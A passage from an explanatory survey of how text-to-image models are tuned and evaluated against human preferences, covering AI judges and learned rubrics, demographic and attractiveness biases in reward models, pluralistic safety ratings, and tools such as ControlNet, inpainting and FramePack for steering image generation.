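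The first figure counts each tie as half a point. Without those half points it drops to 26.5%, because the model so often gave both images the same score. The rules fix this problem, but replacing Qwen with Gemini improved agreement much more than adding rules to either model. The best judge in the table still disagreed with the experts on more than a quarter of pairs. On HPSv3's own test data, HPSv3 reached 74.0% and Qwen with learned rules 63.9%, so a large set of labels still helps on images similar to the labelled ones.

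Kao and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the learned rules. Thirty graduate students then chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, one each from the untuned model, a version tuned on an ordinary reward model, a version tuned on rules from an earlier method, and the AutoRubric-T2I version. They chose the AutoRubric-T2I image in 44.8% of the 600 choices, where chance would give 25%. This is decent evidence that people preferred its images, but with only 20 prompts, the reported margin of error of about 4 points is probably too narrow.

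The method needs fewer labels but more computation. Learning the rules takes two to four hours on four GPUs, but each image then needs 20 checks instead of one. A training run with 40,000 images would need 800,000 checks. The figure of 256 pairs leaves out the human choices in the validation set and any used to build the existing reward model that helps select the pairs.

### SAIL: a small set of labels, then self-ranking

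*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) starts with more human choices but needs no separate judge. It uses Diffusion-DPO to train an image model on 50,000 pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, about 6% of the total. The model then ranks its own pictures.

It can do this because the comparison of prediction errors in Diffusion-DPO also works as a score for each picture:

score = original model's error on the image − current model's error on the image

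If the original model's error is 1.0 on each of two pictures, and the current model's errors are 0.90 and 0.95, the scores are 0.10 and 0.05, so the first picture ranks higher. SAIL averages the errors over ten random draws of noise to make the ranking steadier.

In each round, the model makes eight pictures for each new prompt and ranks them. The best and worst become a new training pair. The program mixes these pairs with some of the original human ones, trains the model on the mixture with DPO and starts again. He and colleagues ran two such rounds on the image model SDXL:

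| Automatic measure | Original SDXL | DPO on about 800,000 human pairs | SAIL with 50,000 human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.13 | 22.59 | 22.51 |
| ImageReward | 0.689 | 0.934 | 0.984 |
| Aesthetics | 6.04 | 6.02 | 6.16 |
| HPSv2 | 26.80 | 27.27 | 27.32 |

SAIL did better on three of the four measures. The exception is PickScore, which was trained on choices made by users of the same web app, so it may best reflect the preferences SAIL was supposed to extend. The paper's comparisons all use automatic measures, several of which were built from large sets of human labels. They show that SAIL can raise those scores with fewer labels, but they don't show that people prefer its pictures.

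The human pairs also remain necessary after the first round. When He and colleagues left them out of the mixture, PickScore fell slightly in the second round instead of rising. Pictures made from different starting noise began to look alike, and the model became less accurate at ranking but more confident.

A person can influence SAIL only through the starting pairs. Changing them would change what the model learns to prefer, but the effect would be hard to predict because the preference is spread across the model's weights rather than written as rules. Nobody reviews the pairs the model creates. A developer could have people review a sample from each round, which would take little work compared with labelling 800,000 pairs.

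### PromptEcho: no labels

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, collected no preferences at all. They had Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, describe about 100,000 images in detail. The descriptions became prompts for the image model, which made eight pictures from each one. The same vision-language model then looked at each new picture and received the instruction "Describe this image in detail." It didn't write a description. The program measured how probable the original description was as an answer:

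reward = average over the description's tokens of log(probability of that token, given the picture and the tokens before it)

As a simplified example, suppose a description has four tokens and three of them have a probability of 0.9. If the picture shows a tablet, the token "tablet" might have a probability of 0.8, which gives an average log probability of −0.13. If there is no tablet, the token's probability might be 0.1 and the average −0.65, so the picture with the tablet gets the higher reward.

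The reward weights every token equally, so it doesn't separate what matters to a user from incidental detail. It is also a poor measure of beauty, because a dull picture can match its description perfectly.

Liu and colleagues evaluated their tuned models without human raters. They used Gemini to compare tuned and untuned models on 2,000 new descriptions from the same source as the training descriptions, judging only how well the pictures followed the prompt. Tuned Z-Image won 61.5% of comparisons and lost 34.7%, while tuned Qwen-Image-2512 won 53.3% and lost 37.0%. The improvement carried over to GenEval, the object test, where Z-Image's score rose from 0.75 to 0.82 even though GenEval's prompts are very different from the descriptions used in training.

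Asking the same vision-language model to write out a score for each picture didn't work. The image model tuned on those scores won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 31.3%. Liu and colleagues say the judge often gave every picture in a group the same score, which left the image model nothing to learn from that group. This doesn't rule out direct scoring, since Jin and colleagues had avoided much of the problem by averaging over the probabilities of the possible scores.

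PromptEcho gives annotators no way to affect the result. The developers determine what counts as a good picture by choosing the vision-language model, the instruction and the images to describe. They can adapt the method to a new goal by changing the instruction. For advertising posters, they instructed the model to read out the marketing text, and the share of posters with completely correct text rose from 68% to 75%, as measured by another AI model. But they have no setting for beauty to adjust if a user complains that the pictures have become ugly.

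Chen and colleagues tuned an image model for appearance without asking anyone to compare images. They selected the more colourful images from a set of professional photographs. Software located the most eye-catching part of each photograph, and an older image model repainted it, usually badly. They treated the original as the preferred image and the repainted copy as the rejected one. Tuning on 512 such pairs gave results comparable to those of preference-based methods on automatic measures.

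The photographers' work sets the standard here, although they never rated anything. A developer can change that standard by choosing different photographs. The colour filter also reflects a judgement about taste, and it could push the model towards vivid pictures whether or not users want them.

### When one AI judge sets the standard

*Qwen-Image-Bench*, published in May 2026, criticises developers for relying on a single AI judge. Its main example is UniGenBench++, a test that uses Gemini 2.5 both to evaluate images and to label the training data for its own judge. Any bias in Gemini's judgements passes into the new judge and its scores. Kao and colleagues report improvements on UniGenBench++, among other tests.

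The Arena results show that the choice of AI judge can determine whether tuning appears to help or harm a model. When the researchers tuned Ideogram-4 with rewards for preference, the checklist and correct text, its win rate against the original was 40.1% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge and 57.9% with GPT-5.4. People didn't vote on this version, so the study can't show which judge was closer to human opinion.

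Qwen-Image-Bench also uses an AI judge, but professional artists helped decide what the judge should look for. The team divided image quality into five broad areas, then split these into 56 specific criteria, such as correct anatomy, legible text and believable contact between objects. Language models drafted prompts to test several criteria at once, and artists rewrote the weak ones and threw out any that were trivial or ambiguous. The final 1,000 prompts come in Chinese and English, half short and half long.

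The art-academy annotators then scored images criterion by criterion. They gave 0 for a clear defect, 1 for an acceptable result and 2 for an excellent one, or marked the criterion as irrelevant. The judge, Q-Judger, was trained on more than 130,000 images that people had labelled this way.

Separate scores make failures easier to find. On the Chinese prompts, no model scored above 20.9 out of 100 for anatomy, a weakness that the overall scores don't show. The overall score still depends on the developers' choice to convert ratings of 0 (defective), 1 (acceptable) and 2 (excellent) into 0, 60 and 100 points. Within a category, two acceptable ratings average 60, while one excellent and one defective rating average 50.

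Q-Judger's ranking of 18 image models correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.92 on Chinese prompts and 0.90 on English ones. This is good evidence that it can rank models, but much weaker evidence that it can judge single images, because mistakes on individual pictures can cancel out over 1,000 prompts. Tuning requires ranking several pictures that one model made from the same prompt, which is harder, so the correlations don't support the paper's suggestion that the benchmark also provides a trustworthy signal for development.

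The artists and annotators influence Q-Judger before it goes into use. A developer can change the weight of each criterion in a few minutes, but changing what Q-Judger scores as correct anatomy would probably require new labels and more training.

### Language models and work that experts find hard to judge

Written rules are also common in training language models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, people wrote a list of principles, and a language model chose which of two answers followed a principle better. Those choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. AutoRule, the earlier method in Kao and colleagues' experiments, extracts rules from a model's explanations of human choices and gives them all equal weight. In both methods, people can easily rewrite a rule, but a model judges how it applies to each answer.

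Replacing human judges with AI works best when people can check the AI's judgments. Anyone can count the fingers in a picture, but the value of a research idea may stay unclear for months. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They chose this task because automating safety research would require models to evaluate ideas that are hard to verify.

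The test contains 92 pairs of proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the test uses only the judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Even then, the estimated agreement among researchers was 77%, and probably lower for an ordinary pair of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, or about 55 of the 92. Random guessing would do that well about 4% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the model can judge proposals at all. A laboratory that used it to choose between proposals would go against the researchers' preference in about two of every five pairs, and would need the researchers' judgements to identify those pairs.

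## Whose judgements the models learn

People often disagree about pictures, just as the researchers in *TASTE* did about proposals. A reward model gives each picture a single score, so developers have to combine many opinions into one. They usually take the average, which can hide a group of people who consistently prefer something else.

### How averaging hides a minority

Suppose ten people compare ten pairs of pictures. Each pair has a glossy picture of a doctor and a plain one, and the glossy picture gets seven of the ten votes every time. A divided group and an undecided group could both produce these votes:

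| | Divided group | Undecided group |
|---|---|---|
| How people vote | Seven always choose glossy, three always choose plain | Each person chooses glossy seven times and plain three times |
| Votes for glossy | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Gap between Bradley–Terry scores | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| If the model only makes glossy pictures | Three people never get the picture they prefer | Everyone gets the picture they prefer seven times in ten |

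A reward model learns the same scores from both groups. To tell the groups apart, a developer has to record who cast each vote and ask each person about many pairs.

Tuning can then exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose the original model makes glossy and plain pictures equally often. Under the standard training objective, a reward gap of 0.85 leads to a 70:30 split when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1. When β is 0.1, the tuned model makes about 4,800 glossy pictures for every plain one. The developer's choice of β therefore affects how often the model makes the pictures the minority prefers.

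Cleaning the data can remove minority tastes before training starts. HPSv3's developers, for instance, screened annotators against artists' choices and kept only the pairs on which people clearly agreed. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that this discards disagreement, where unconventional tastes would show up. They also note that 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40.

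Averaging ratings causes the same problem, because an image that people either love or hate can get the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre. AVA, a large photography dataset, kept the full spread of ratings for this reason, and its creators found that the photographs people disagreed about tended to be unconventional.

### A scorer built on a few people's ratings

Developers trained the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor on AVA to score how good an image looks, reducing each photograph's ratings to an average. Developers used the predictor to select training pictures for early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, and researchers still use it to evaluate generated images. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted video to trace how the predictor was made.

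Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built the predictor alone and chose its design and mix of training data by personal taste. About 60% of the training images came from AVA, whose ratings come from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%.

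Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but none came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian collections.

The researchers see this as a bias towards western taste, but the type of object probably matters too. No Greek or Roman piece reached 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects did. A second test, on mostly western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, gives clearer evidence of a preference for realism. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso.

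The predictor also affected which people appeared in the training data. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely to pass the 6.5 cut-off, while images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to.

### Attractive faces get higher scores

Some biases are common to most raters, so recruiting more people wouldn't remove them. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a good image. They analysed answers from 47 participants, each of whom ranked 20 sets of four faces. The participants believed AI had made all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, and others by their own aesthetic preference. The participants then rated how attractive each face was.

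The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, because neither could be the better AI-generated image. Under both instructions, participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive. If attractiveness made no difference, a pattern this strong would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The effect was larger when people ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity reduced the bias but didn't remove it. But participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

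To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers used the participants' choices to simulate Elo ratings. When they paired the more attractive AI face with the less attractive real face from each set, the AI faces led by about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When they instead paired more attractive real faces with less attractive AI ones, the real faces led by only 12 Elo points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller, at 10 points out of 100 compared with 34. The simulations show that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but they don't measure how much it distorts any existing one.

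Reward models appear to learn the same bias. Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs of faces and used software to vary 40 attributes one at a time, such as age, nose shape and attractiveness. They then measured how closely each attribute tracked the score:

| Preference model | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
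| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

The editing software may have changed other things along with attractiveness. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. ImageReward was the least affected, possibly because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste, although the models differ in other ways too.

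The bias can override what a user asks for. The researchers requested "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, a method that leaves the image model's weights unchanged, to raise the pictures' scores. ReNO makes a picture, calculates which small changes to the starting noise would raise the score, makes those changes, and repeats. With HPSv2.1 as the scorer and PixArt-α as the image model, the pictures moved further from the request as their scores rose, with average attractiveness going from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

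### Correcting the votes or the scores

Mannering and colleagues suggest changing how developers collect judgements. Besides asking about fidelity, developers could have annotators rate several qualities separately before giving an overall ranking, as ImageReward's annotators did. Developers could also control how long annotators spend on each image. Slower participants showed less bias in the study, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

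For reward models that already exist, they propose adjusting the score:

corrected score = score + a × predicted attractiveness + b

Software chooses a and b so that the corrected scores stay close to the originals but contain as little information as possible about attractiveness. If a were −0.5, for example, a face with a predicted attractiveness of 0.9 would lose 0.45 points and one at 0.2 would lose 0.10. In tests on four preference models and five image models, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell to 0.11 or less in all 20 combinations.

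The correction depends on a second model that predicts attractiveness, and that model learned from another group's ratings. It may also remove some deserved credit, since an image model could draw attractive faces with fewer defects. The tests covered only the scores, so they don't show whether tuning on corrected scores would give better pictures. Developers also have to want the correction, and Alibaba's portrait reward for Qwen-Image-2.0 includes facial attractiveness as a goal.

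### How optimisation changes the people in pictures

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to study gender and race. They tested SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD, three image models that can make a picture in one step.

One set of prompts named the person's race and gender but asked for nothing sexual, such as a photo of a Black woman holding a mobile phone. A classifier checked each picture for sexual content before and after optimisation. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. Bare skin also increased more for women. The tastes of the web-app users whose choices trained PickScore may partly explain this, but the experiment didn't trace the effect to particular votes.

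Other prompts named only an occupation, such as "a photo of a doctor". The researchers searched for starting noise that led to a doctor of a particular race and gender, then optimised that noise. A program labelled the resulting pictures by comparing each one with the average features of eight groups of real people, who had reported their own race and gender. After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the pictures that had started with Black subjects were labelled White. Pictures that had started with White subjects nearly always kept that label. Because software assigned the labels, the exact percentages may be off, but the paper prints examples in which the person visibly changes.

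ReNO optimises one picture at a time, so these results don't show what happens when a developer tunes a model's weights. Mannering and colleagues tested this on a small scale by tuning a face generator on PickScore. The faces became younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White.

Whether optimisation shifts the people in images towards male or female depends on the scorer and possibly on the prompt. When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised pictures of people at work with ImageReward, more than 39% of the female subjects were labelled male afterwards. When Mannering and colleagues optimised portraits with HPSv2.1, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 the other way.

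Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward tended to rank images of White subjects highest, even when the caption used a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the difference in scores between images of men and women tended to follow the proportion of women in each job in the United States. A scorer like this would rate a picture of a typical jobholder above an equally good picture of an unusual one.

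### The skin-lightness audit

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) seems to disagree. Xu slightly lightened or darkened the skin in 210 real photographs of faces without changing anything else. Each face had seven versions, including the original. Xu scored them all with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.

The LAION predictor and PickScore scored the original photograph near the top, and gave lower scores when the skin was made lighter or darker. Xu then changed the brightness of everything except the skin by the same amount. Scores fell by about as much, so apparently these two scorers gave lower scores because the image differed from the original photograph, not because of skin colour itself. The pattern did not hold for ImageReward or HPSv2.

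Xu also ran the test on 54 AI-generated faces and got very different results. The LAION predictor gave higher scores to faces with darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions made the selected skin about one step darker on a six-step scale used by dermatologists, but caused no detectable shift on real faces. Xu concludes that audits based only on generated faces can get both the size and the direction of a bias wrong.

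The two audits measure different things, so their results don't conflict. Xu compares each face only with altered versions of itself. Suppose a scorer gives one person's photograph 5.0 and another's 4.5, and takes off 0.1 whenever the skin tone is changed. Xu's method would find the same 0.1 penalty for both people and no bias. Abdel Magid and colleagues compare different people, so their method would find the 0.5 gap. Xu also left hair and facial features unchanged, though they affect how people perceive race. The prompts differed too, since Xu's was always just "a photo".

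Xu therefore says the results neither confirm nor refute the earlier findings, which is more cautious than the paper's title. The warning about generated faces weakens part of the earlier audit, because its matched images were also synthetic and some of the score differences could come from how a generator draws different groups. It matters much less for the optimisation results, because those measure changes in the pictures themselves.

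Xu tested whether the effect of lighter and darker skin on the scores differed between seven racial and ethnic groups. Only HPSv2 showed differences that remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and they were tiny. With 30 faces per group, the study could easily have missed modest differences in the other three scorers.

### Where people disagree about harm

Averaging has more serious consequences when people judge whether an image is harmful. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected a dataset called DIVE to study this. They recruited raters through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and divided them into 30 groups by gender (two categories), age (three) and ethnicity (five). They aimed for 23 to 25 people in each group and kept 637 raters after excluding those who failed quality checks.

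The raters judged 1,000 prompt-image pairs in total, and most raters judged about 50. The images came from a challenge in which people tried to make image models produce unsafe pictures. The researchers favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so DIVE shows where opinions differ but not how often people disagree about ordinary pictures. For each image, raters said on a five-point scale how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

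Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average differences between groups were fairly small. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. Age alone made almost no difference. The gaps narrowed when people estimated how others would feel.

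Combining age with race revealed differences that age alone hid. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a figure above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Raters aged 18 to 27 scored 1.04 overall, but Black raters of that age scored 1.39, a difference that a panel balanced only by age could miss.

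These differences can change whether an image is flagged as unsafe. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that only one side would flag. Of the 450 images in the category for bias and stereotypes, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would have passed, while White raters passed 17 that the others would have flagged. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men would have passed.

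The usual safety checks also missed many of the images that DIVE's raters considered harmful, especially biased ones. A majority of raters trained in safety policy and two automatic classifiers all judged 307 of the 450 images in the bias category to be safe. They agreed much less often that an image was safe when the category was explicit or violent content. However, nobody recorded the trained raters' demographics, so the study can't show whether their backgrounds or their training led them to judge images differently from DIVE's raters.

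### Aesthetic tuning and artistic range

Some users deliberately ask for ugly, blurred or disturbing images. Guo and colleagues argue that tuning every model towards one idea of beauty narrows what these users can make. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to request qualities that annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Then they generated images from both the original and rewritten captions.

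DanceFlux, a version of the image model Flux tuned partly on HPSv2.1, mostly failed to reflect the changes to the prompts. In about 64% of cases, its image for the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its image for the original prompt did. An AI judge made these comparisons, though it agreed well with human raters in a separate check.

Reward models made similar mistakes. Given the rewritten prompt and both images, HPSv3 agreed with the AI judge on which image fitted better only 38% of the time, while CLIP, the older text-matching model, agreed 91% of the time. That suggests the problem is what HPSv3 learned to reward, since a much simpler model could match the images to the prompts. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while attractive AI images typically get 10 to 15.

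The bias extends to emotions. The researchers made pairs of images that differed mainly in facial expression. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher only 19% of the time. DanceFlux drew happy faces reliably but often failed to draw angry, fearful or sad ones.

Some of their other results suggest that tuning on people's preferences doesn't have to narrow a model's range. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste, did best of the Flux models. Google's Nano Banana handled both conventional and deliberately ugly requests well. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium became more conventional after tuning on PickScore, but with no significant drop in how often it followed the rewritten prompts. How strongly a developer tunes a model, and on which scores, seems to matter more than whether the model learns from preferences at all.

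*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (2026) takes the argument further, claiming that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have given Manet's *Olympia* a low score. It argues that new artistic movements have historically had to go through this kind of rejection, so tuning towards present taste would suppress them. Even if this is right, rejection is a poor guide to future value, since people also reject many pictures that never find admirers. The argument is a good reason to let users depart from current taste, but it doesn't establish what else a developer should reward.

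### Separate scores, personal models or one standard

*Pluralistic alignment* means tuning or evaluating a model so that differences between groups of people are kept rather than averaged away. Taylor and colleagues recommend it for aesthetics, and Rastogi and colleagues for safety. Each of the several ways to attempt it solves only part of the problem.

The simplest step is to broaden the panel of raters. This can catch harms that a narrow panel would miss, but it doesn't help much with taste if the developer still averages the votes. In the example of the doctor pictures, if half the panel strongly preferred the glossy picture and half the plain one, the reward model would learn to score the two equally, even though no one on the panel did. The developer also has to choose how much weight to give each group. DIVE gave all 30 groups roughly equal weight, which is useful for comparing them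 but doesn't match their shares of any real population.

Separate scores for each group would let a developer see that a change pleased one group and annoyed another. They are much less useful for predicting what one person wants, because people in the same group also disagree. A probability of 0.57 is only slightly better than a coin toss. Someone would also have to decide which group each user belongs to, and many users would reasonably object to getting different pictures because of their ethnicity.

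There is only poor evidence that an AI judge can stand in for a group of people, though developers may be tempted to use one because collecting enough ratings from every group is expensive. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small language model to rate images as a member of a given group would, the correlation with that group's real ratings rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still low. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on judging the looks and emotional effect of photographs, and found that giving the models a person's identity often increased stereotyping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, predicted fear more often for women, younger people and those with less education. Larger models generally did better, and all of these models are now old, so current ones may be less prone to stereotyping.

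Personal models avoid the need to group people. They suit matters of taste, because the person who typed the request knows best what it was for, as Kirstain and colleagues' test with outsiders suggested. But a personal model needs a record of each user's choices, which new users don't have, and it could keep steering people towards what they liked before. It also serves only the person using it, and a user who likes sexualised pictures of women may be satisfied with a model that harms the women it depicts.

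The case for one common standard is partly practical. A developer can test and explain one standard more easily than thousands, and most people probably want an attractive picture when they haven't asked for anything else. Some qualities also depend little on taste. If a user asks for an ordinary photograph of a doctor, six fingers on one hand is a mistake whatever the user's background.

Guo and colleagues accept that a model may follow general preferences by default, but they object when the default overrides an explicit request, because this implies that users' own taste is wrong and pushes them towards the majority's. This seems to be the strongest part of their case, and Nano Banana's results suggest that a model can offer a conventional default without ignoring unusual requests. By the same principle, someone who asked for a plain face would get one. Tools for steering or personalising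 a model can help, but only if tuning hasn't removed the model's ability to make such pictures.

Harm is harder to leave to individual choice, because a service has to decide whether to show a picture at all. The service still doesn't have to rely on the average score. Suppose 3 of 30 groups give an image the maximum harm score of 5 and the other 27 give it a 1. The average is 1.4, so the image would pass an ordinary threshold. A rule that sends an image to a human reviewer whenever any group strongly objects would catch it. But the service would need several raters from each group for every image, or one careless answer could trigger a review. DIVE averaged only about one rating per group for each image.

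## Steering a model while making an image

Even when a model can make an unusual picture, users often can't get it with words alone. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a study participant who used 21 words to ask for a large bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed, big windows and plenty of light. After the participant answered questions about materials, colours and furniture, the description grew to 160 words, but it still didn't say exactly where anything stood.

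The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, and the user can't predict how. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scholars Train Generative AI To Be Better Creative Collaborators* (2026), the computer scientist Maneesh Agrawala gives the example of someone who asks for a suburban single-family home and gets a modern duplex.

People who draw together also misunderstand each other, but they can talk and sketch until they agree on what they mean. Agrawala's team, funded by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has run several studies of people doing creative tasks together. The researchers analyse chat logs and sketches to see how participants establish shared concepts, and they hope to build tools that let people and models do the same. Stanford HAI reports no participant numbers or results, so the studies explain the team's approach without yet providing evidence for it.

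*When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026), a survey, notes that users who start without a clear idea often work out what they want by generating images and revising their requests in response. A prompt, click or rating therefore only partly shows what a user wants, and what they want can change during the session.

### Sketches, poses and other spatial guides

A pose is easier to draw than to describe. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets a user give Stable Diffusion a guide image along with the prompt. The guide can be a rough sketch, a stick figure in the right pose, or a depth map, which shows how far away each part of the scene is.

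The difficulty is teaching an existing model to follow guides without damaging what it already knows. The largest datasets for a specific kind of guide have about 100,000 images, while Stable Diffusion learned from a collection 50,000 times that size. Ordinary training on the small dataset could make the model overfit and forget much of what it had learned. ControlNet avoids this in three steps:

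1. It locks the original model's weights.
2. It makes a trainable copy of the encoder, the part of the network that analyses the noisy image, and of the middle block that follows it.
3. It joins the copy to the original through layers whose weights all start at zero.

For one block of the network, the result is

output = F(x) + Z₂(F_copy(x + Z₁(guide)))

Here F is the locked block, x is its input, F_copy is the trainable copy, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the zero-initialised layers. At the start of training, Z₂ outputs zero for any input, so the output is exactly F(x) and the model draws as well as it did before.

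A layer whose weights start at zero can still learn. If it multiplies its input by a weight w, a small change in w changes the output in proportion to the input, even when w is zero. Training can therefore move w away from zero as long as the input from the copy isn't zero. When the researchers used randomly initialised layers instead, the results were about as poor as those of a much simpler design. They think the random signals damaged the copy early in training.

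The training program also leaves out half of the prompts, so that the copy learns to recognise objects from the guide alone. For thousands of training steps, the model's images don't follow the guide, and then they suddenly start to, in one run at step 6,133. A user can combine a pose with a depth map by adding the outputs of two ControlNets.

Twelve people ranked pictures that five methods had made from 20 hand-drawn sketches, with 5 as the best rank. One of the methods, ControlNet, averaged 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for fidelity to the sketch. For Sketch-Guided Diffusion, an older method, strengthening the guidance raised fidelity from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered quality from 3.21 to 2.52. The study shows that ControlNet follows sketches well, but the participants only ranked finished pictures, so it doesn't show whether sketching helps people get the picture they had in mind.

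### Changing one region

An illustrator who likes the doctor's face in an image but not the tablet can mark the tablet and describe a replacement. Ko, Park and colleagues (2023) show an early example in *Large-scale Text-to-Image Generation Models for Visual Artists' Creative Works*. They brushed over a cat watching a monitor and had OpenAI's DALL-E replace the cat with Darth Vader.

One way to do this needs no extra training. At every denoising step, the program combines two images:

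combined image = mask × model's image + (1 − mask) × original image with matching noise

The mask is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it. The model can therefore change only that region, but it receives the surroundings as input at every step, so it can match their lighting and perspective.

Ko and colleagues also interviewed 28 visual artists working across 35 kinds of art. The artists thought image models could automate some work, suggest ideas and help them communicate with others, but found the models of the time hard to fit into their work. The researchers recommended letting artists give instructions in forms other than text and adapt models to their own fields. Image models have improved greatly since then, so the interviews are more useful for understanding what artists wanted than for judging current tools.

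### Scenes written as code

Repainting a region is a clumsy way to move every pawn on a chessboard. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Scene Language*, instead had a language model turn a request into a description of a 3D scene with three parts:

- **A program** sets out where things are and how they repeat.
- **Words** name each kind of thing, such as "pawn".
- **Embeddings**, which are lists of numbers, capture details of appearance that are hard to put into words.

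For a chessboard, the program defines a square once and repeats it 64 times, then places the pawns in each row 0.125 units apart. Separate software turns the scene into a picture. The user can read the program and change a number, or ask the language model to do it. Doubling the spacing would move the pawns without changing the board.

The researchers asked 103 people which of three videos best matched a prompt, and people preferred the Scene Language's videos to those from two other methods. On nine prompts that specified a number of objects, it got the number right every time, while each of the other methods did so once. A program should have its biggest advantage in counting. The participants didn't edit any code, so the study doesn't show whether artists would find a program easier to control than a prompt. Artists who can't read code would have to rely on the language model to make changes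 and explain them.

The Stanford team's tools also include FramePack, for video. A model that builds a video a few frames at a time needs earlier frames as input, and each takes up about 1,560 tokens at a modest resolution, so a hundred would take 156,000. *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2025) compresses the frames so that the most recent one keeps its full size, the one before it gets half, the next a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the earlier frames never take up more than about 3,120 tokens, however long the video is.

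Stanford HAI describes FramePack as prioritising scenes by their importance to the story, but the paper's basic version gives priority to the most recent frames. A developer can instead keep the opening frame at full size, which is useful when the user supplied it. FramePack can also generate the frames in reverse order, working back towards the user's picture so that errors don't accumulate. *TempoMaster* (2025), a paper on a competing method, found that FramePack's videos often had little movement. FramePack makes long videos practical to generate, but it gives the user much less direct control than a sketch or a program does.

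### Models trained on an artist's own work

A prompt can't teach a model a style it has never learned. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, in *Towards Personalizing Generative AI with Small Data for Co-Creation*, recommend that artists train models on their own small collections of images. Several techniques adapt a large model:

- **Textual Inversion** learns an embedding that works like a new word for a subject or style.
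- **DreamBooth** fine-tunes the model on a few pictures and links their subject to a new keyword.
- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** learns a compact correction to the model's weights. A 1,000 × 1,000 grid of weights has a million numbers, but a correction made by multiplying a 1,000 × 8 grid by an 8 × 1,000 grid needs only 16,000.

Artists can also train a small model from scratch. Users of Playform, a service for doing this, often uploaded fewer than 100 images. With so few, an artist can look through the whole collection, swap some pictures and see how the results change. But training can take hours or days, image quality is usually lower, and some models end up making nearly the same picture every time. A small model may also copy the quirks of its training pictures too closely, though some artists want that.

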